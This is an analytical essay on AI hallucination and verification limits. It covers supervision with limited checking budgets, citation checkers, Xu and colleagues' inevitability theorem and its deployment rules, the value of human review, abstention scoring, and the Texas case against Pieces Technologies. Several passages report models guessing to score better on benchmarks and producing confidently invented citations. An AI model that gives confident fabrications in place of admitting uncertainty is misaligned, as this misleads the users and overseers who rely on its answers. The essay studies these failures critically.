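A proof checker can't verify the answers to most questions. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that for such questions retrieval shifts the difficulty to verification, which is limited by the supervisor's resources. They imagine someone asking what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't.

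A model that sees only the question must behave the same way in both worlds. To be honest 90% of the time in each, it would need a 90% chance of giving the conclusion and a 90% chance of declining, but these add up to more than 100%. Retrieval removes this obstacle because the model can look for the study, though it still has to learn what to do with the documents it finds.

Mason and Anand assume that the supervisor who rewards the model can do only a limited amount of checking. If finding out whether the study exists would exceed that limit, the supervisor sees the same plausible answer either way and gives it the same reward. They conclude that the model cannot learn to answer when the study exists and decline when it doesn't. Adding more judges doesn't help if each one sees only the text that the previous judge passed on.

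This conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. The supervisor gives no useful signal about answers that are hard to check, but the model may learn from easier questions to decline when its documents offer no support, and then do the same on the harder ones. Mason and Anand also limit the result to supervision during use and exclude training data that people can check without time pressure, which is a strange restriction for a theorem about learning. They checked their theorems by computer, and they acknowledge that the remaining question is whether the definitions match real systems.

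Their experiment better supports the practical point that a limited checking budget leaves errors behind. They asked four models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters 200 questions, half of them unanswerable. Without checking, 75.8% of the responses were right. They then checked a fixed share of responses and replaced any fabrication they found with an abstention. One method chose which responses to check by their length, and another used *entropy*, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. The last combined entropy with a search for cited sources.

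| Share checked | Accuracy using length | Accuracy using entropy | Accuracy using entropy and citation search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

At these rates, 1,000 unchecked responses would contain 242 errors. Checking 300 responses selected by the best method would leave 82 errors, while checking 300 selected at random would leave about 169. Citations needed a separate search because the models produced invented citations with more confidence than real ones.

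### What rules miss

A citation checker is a simple guardrail that might require every case in an answer to appear in a legal database. This would catch an invented case, but its results depend on the database. If a model cited 100 genuine cases and the database contained only 90 of them, the checker would report a hallucination rate of 10% even though the model had invented nothing. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* makes this general point about reported error rates in law.

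The rule would also accept the answer that relied on *Casey*, since *Casey* exists. A developer could require that the case still be good law, but the new rule would reject the true sentence "*Dobbs* overruled *Casey*" because *Casey* is no longer good law. To apply the rule properly, the checker must work out what the sentence uses the case for. A formal rule cannot do that until something translates the sentence into the rule's terms, and if a language model does the translating, its errors pass into the check. Bowen Xu makes a similar objection to trained hallucination detectors, which also have to generalise to new inputs and so can be wrong.

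*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested how well language models check legal citations. The researchers had found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was rising each year. They based their test on the errors in actual filings, inserting mistakes into 1,300 short excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 working as an agent did best, catching 84.4% of the errors. All five models tested had trouble with subtler errors.

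GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55.0%. If this score and the share of errors caught come from the same pooled counts, only about 41% of its warnings were correct. For every 100 errors in a set of briefs, it would catch 84, miss 16 and wrongly flag about 120 other passages, so someone would have to check about 200 warnings to find the 84 errors.

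GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps to check each excerpt. Liu and colleagues add that both AI systems and litigants are at a disadvantage without subscriptions to the commercial databases that hold many legal sources.

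## The rule against unsupervised use in safety-critical decisions

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli also drew advice about deployment from their theorem, and they changed it between versions. The first version, from January 2024, gave two rules. The first was that nobody should use language models for critical decisions without guardrails and *fences* (a list of critical tasks that must never be fully automated). The second was that models must not make safety-critical decisions without human control, even if they have guardrails and fences: "no LLM should make decisions about human life".

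The revised version of February 2025 merges the two and rules out automatic use in safety-critical decisions without "external aids like guardrails, fences, knowledge base, and human control". Human control is now one of several listed aids, and the revision drops the sentence about human life. The premise that "All LLMs will hallucinate" now covers only models that learn from input-output pairs alone and serve as general problem solvers.

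The new wording is unclear about whether a developer needs all four aids or only some. The word "like" suggests that they are examples, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) restates the rule with an "or" between them. If any one aid is enough, a model with a good database could choose a patient's treatment without a human, which the first version ruled out. But the new version still describes the human role as "paramount", which would be odd if a database could replace it.

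Of these aids, a guardrail or a database may make an automatic decision more reliable, while a fence or a person in control makes the decision no longer automatic. The revised rule does not settle the hardest case, which is how good a guardrail or database must be before a model can act alone.

### From the theorem to the rule

Xu and colleagues call the rule a "direct corollary" of the inevitability of hallucination. In the paper's first version, they applied that phrase only to guardrails and fences and gave separate reasons for human control. They later merged these points into one rule, so the phrase now covers the whole list, including human control.

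The rule against unsupervised use in safety-critical decisions is not a true corollary of Theorem 3, because it needs further premises. The model must get the task in question wrong, its errors must fall on inputs that occur in use, and errors of that kind must be unacceptable. Theorem 3 establishes none of these, because it guarantees only that each model fails in some world, which may have nothing to do with medicine or engineering.

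Theorem E3 in the appendix, however, shows that a model can learn some classes of functions perfectly. Suppose an alarm should sound at a pressure of n bar or more, and a model has to learn the whole number n from examples. It can try the possible thresholds in increasing order and use the first one that fits all the examples so far. If n is 7, the "no alarm" examples for 0 to 6 bar rule out the thresholds from 0 to 6. The model then uses 7 and makes no more mistakes, even at pressures that were not in the examples.

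The theorem doesn't provide a way to tell when a model has reached this state. After those seven examples, a threshold of 8 bar fits the data as well as one of 9 bar. An eighth example decides between them here, but for some classes of functions, no number of examples is enough to be certain. If a function gives 0 everywhere apart from a finite number of exceptions, there could always be one more exception. Theorem E3 also shows only that some suitable model exists. Picking out the fifth character of a string is learnable in this sense, but all five models in the 2024 experiments failed at it on longer strings.

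Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not account for errors on problems within a model's computing power. They consider this limitation "not critical" to the question they answered, which is right for the theorem. But it matters a great deal for the deployment rule, because some safety-critical tasks, such as checking a prescription against a list of allergies, take very little computation. The revised version's example of financial harm is an airline that was held responsible for bad advice its chatbot gave a passenger, an error that no complexity bound explains.

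They also list as a limitation the assumption that every question has one fixed answer. In medicine, the available information often doesn't determine the answer. If 70% of patients with certain symptoms have one disease and 30% have another, a model or a doctor who must name one disease from those symptoms alone will be wrong at least 30% of the time.

The rule may still be sensible, but the case for it has to come from observed error rates and the harm that errors cause.

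### Human values and the cost of checking

Xu and colleagues also argue for human control on grounds that do not depend on hallucination. They say that safety-critical decisions usually require understanding, empathy and ethical judgement, which are very difficult and perhaps impossible to compute. For example, if two patients need the last intensive-care bed, people could object to a model choosing between them even if it had every medical fact right.

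This supports the stricter first version, since a database of facts would not supply the missing judgement. But the claim that such judgement may be uncomputable comes without a proof, and the revised version softens the description of human values from "much more complex than validity" in 2024 to "arguably more complex". The argument is also weak for decisions where everyone agrees on the right action, such as stopping a train at a red signal.

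Both versions defend the use of language models, and Xu and colleagues describe a trade-off between precision and efficiency. They accept occasional mistakes where the speed and volume of work are overwhelming, but say that people can and must check the output where precision is critical. They also count hallucination as an advantage in art and design, where an unexpected output may give someone an idea. The defence doesn't deal with emergencies, which can require both speed and precision.

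A simple calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, r the share of errors that a reviewer catches, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a check. Checking is worthwhile when

p × r × L > c.

Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, and each check costs $1. If an error costs $5, a check saves 8 cents on average and isn't worth making. If an error costs $10,000, a check saves $160 on average. These results would hardly change if a perfect model were possible in theory, because they depend on the error rate of the model in use.

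### What a human reviewer adds

The diagonal proof of Theorem 3 can treat a model and its database as one computable function. Nobody has shown that a person is a computable function, so the theorem does not automatically cover a system that includes a person, but this doesn't make such a system reliable.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. A reviewer who catches and corrects 80% of the 100 errors leaves 20. But if the reviewer also overturns 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, that adds 99 errors, for a total of 119. In this example, review reduces errors only if the reviewer overturns less than about 0.8% of the correct decisions. That limit is lower for a more accurate model.

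Reviewers may also trust the model too much. Cossio lists *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, among the biases that make hallucination more dangerous, and notes that such biases persist despite warnings. Cossio still treats human validation as a necessary response to the theorem. It may be necessary in some uses, but how much it protects depends on how well reviewers check the output.

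Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that they must catch.

### Declining to answer

A model can also leave difficult cases to someone else by answering "I don't know". In the first version of their paper, Xu and colleagues wrote that any other answer is unreliable when a problem is beyond a model's computing power. This is too strong, because a "yes" to a subset-sum question is reliable when the model also gives a subset that adds up to the target.

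The revised version replaces this remark with the narrower claim that a model will be wrong in some formal world if it answers any question outside its training data. This claim doesn't count abstention as an error, although the formal definition does. Xu and colleagues also allowed abstention in their test on the order of coded binary numbers, where a model could pass by answering "unknown" to every question that involved a string missing from the examples. Instead, the models tended to contradict themselves, for example by answering "unknown" about one order and "true" about the reverse.

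Imamura distinguishes two properties to describe what a system gives up by abstaining. A system is *sound* if every "yes" or "no" it gives is correct. It *covers* a set of questions if it answers "yes" or "no" to all of them. In arithmetic with addition and multiplication, for example, no program that always finishes can be sound and also cover every question.

Another standard example concerns programs that take their own text as input. Suppose a checker says "yes" to every program that then prints 0 and "no" to every program that prints 1. It may abstain on all the others, including those that run forever. Someone can now write a program that runs the checker on whatever text it receives, prints 1 if the checker says "yes", and prints 0 otherwise. Given this program, the checker cannot be right:

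- If it says "yes", the program prints 1, so the answer should have been "no".
- If it says "no" or abstains, the program prints 0, so the answer should have been "yes".

This is a worst-case result, and Imamura notes that it gives no estimate of how often deployed systems err. It also doesn't apply to every subject. For example, an algorithm can in principle correctly determine whether any statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and order is true. Many safety checks, such as comparing a dose with a fixed limit, are far simpler.

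### Why models guess

Models often guess when they could abstain, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while abstaining has none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this grading.

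In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three rows below are their results, and the other rows are derived from them.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |
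| Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions if an error costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-thinking-mini but made almost three times as many errors. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined far more questions, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. With a penalty of even one point per wrong answer, both models would have scored below a model that declined every question.

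The fifth row shows how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. This guessing rate is easy to confuse with the error rate. A model that answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other two wrong has a guessing rate of 100% but an error rate of 2%.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how much an error costs. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t) points. A model with confidence p then expects to score

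p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points, and for 90% it is 9. A developer can therefore set a higher threshold where mistakes do more harm. In the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast a made-up meaning for an acronym with a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry.

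They also tested a simple way to reduce guessing in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This cut errors for all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But better scoring may not be enough if customers prefer confident answers. Imamura cites experiments in which many users preferred falsehoods to an admission of ignorance.

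Kalai and colleagues also argue that hallucination is inevitable "only for base models", which have been trained on large amounts of text but have had no further training. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they show that a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Unlike Theorem 3, this result gives an approximate minimum error rate for a recognisable kind of question.

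The bound applies to *calibrated* models, whose probabilities match how often things occur in the training text. Later training can make a model uncalibrated. Santosh Vempala, who co-authored the work with Kalai and colleagues, said when presenting it that such training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The model would then give no false answers, but it could still say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues expect accuracy to stay below 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone can determine.

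If a model in a safety-critical system abstains on 52% of cases, someone else has to decide them, perhaps urgently. A patient monitor that gives no assessment when it is uncertain whether a patient is getting worse avoids a false statement, but the patient may still need help.

### What a reliability claim needs

People who call a model reliable can mean very different things, and each claim requires its own evidence.

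| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Never wrong on anything | No evidence could be enough, because Theorem 3 rules this out for any computable model that must answer every question |
| Never wrong on a defined task | An exact description of the task, and either a proof that covers every permitted input or a test of all of them |
| Wrong at a stated rate on stated inputs | A definition of an error, a random sample of those inputs, and reviewers who can recognise errors |
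| Right whenever it answers | A proof or a reliable check that covers every answer, together with the share of questions answered |

A system that accepts only computer-checked proofs can be right whenever it answers. The share of questions it answers also matters, because a system that never answers would never be wrong. For most other uses, a stated error rate is the most a developer can hope to establish. Suzuki and colleagues' probability result shows that Theorem 3 does not rule out a very low rate, but a rate measured on one hospital's records may not hold at another.

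Texas disputed a claim of this kind by Pieces Technologies, which sold software that summarised patients' records for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time, according to a September 2024 press release from the Texas Attorney General's office. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the state considered this figure "likely inaccurate" and alleged that the company may have broken Texas consumer-protection law.

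The two sides settled. According to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must disclose what the figure means and how the company calculated it. Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* explains that Pieces can instead have an independent auditor support the claim. Pieces paid no money. It told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed its hallucination rate was accurate, so the settlement did not establish the true rate.

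The required disclosures matter because "1 in 100,000" is incomplete without a unit. If it means one severe error per 100,000 sentences, then about one in 5,000 20-sentence summaries has a severe error. "Severe" also needs a definition, since a strict one could exclude most mistakes. If staff correct summaries before anyone counts the errors, the figure measures the software and the staff together.

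Establishing such a low rate also takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no severe errors. If they found one, they would need a total sample of about 474,000.
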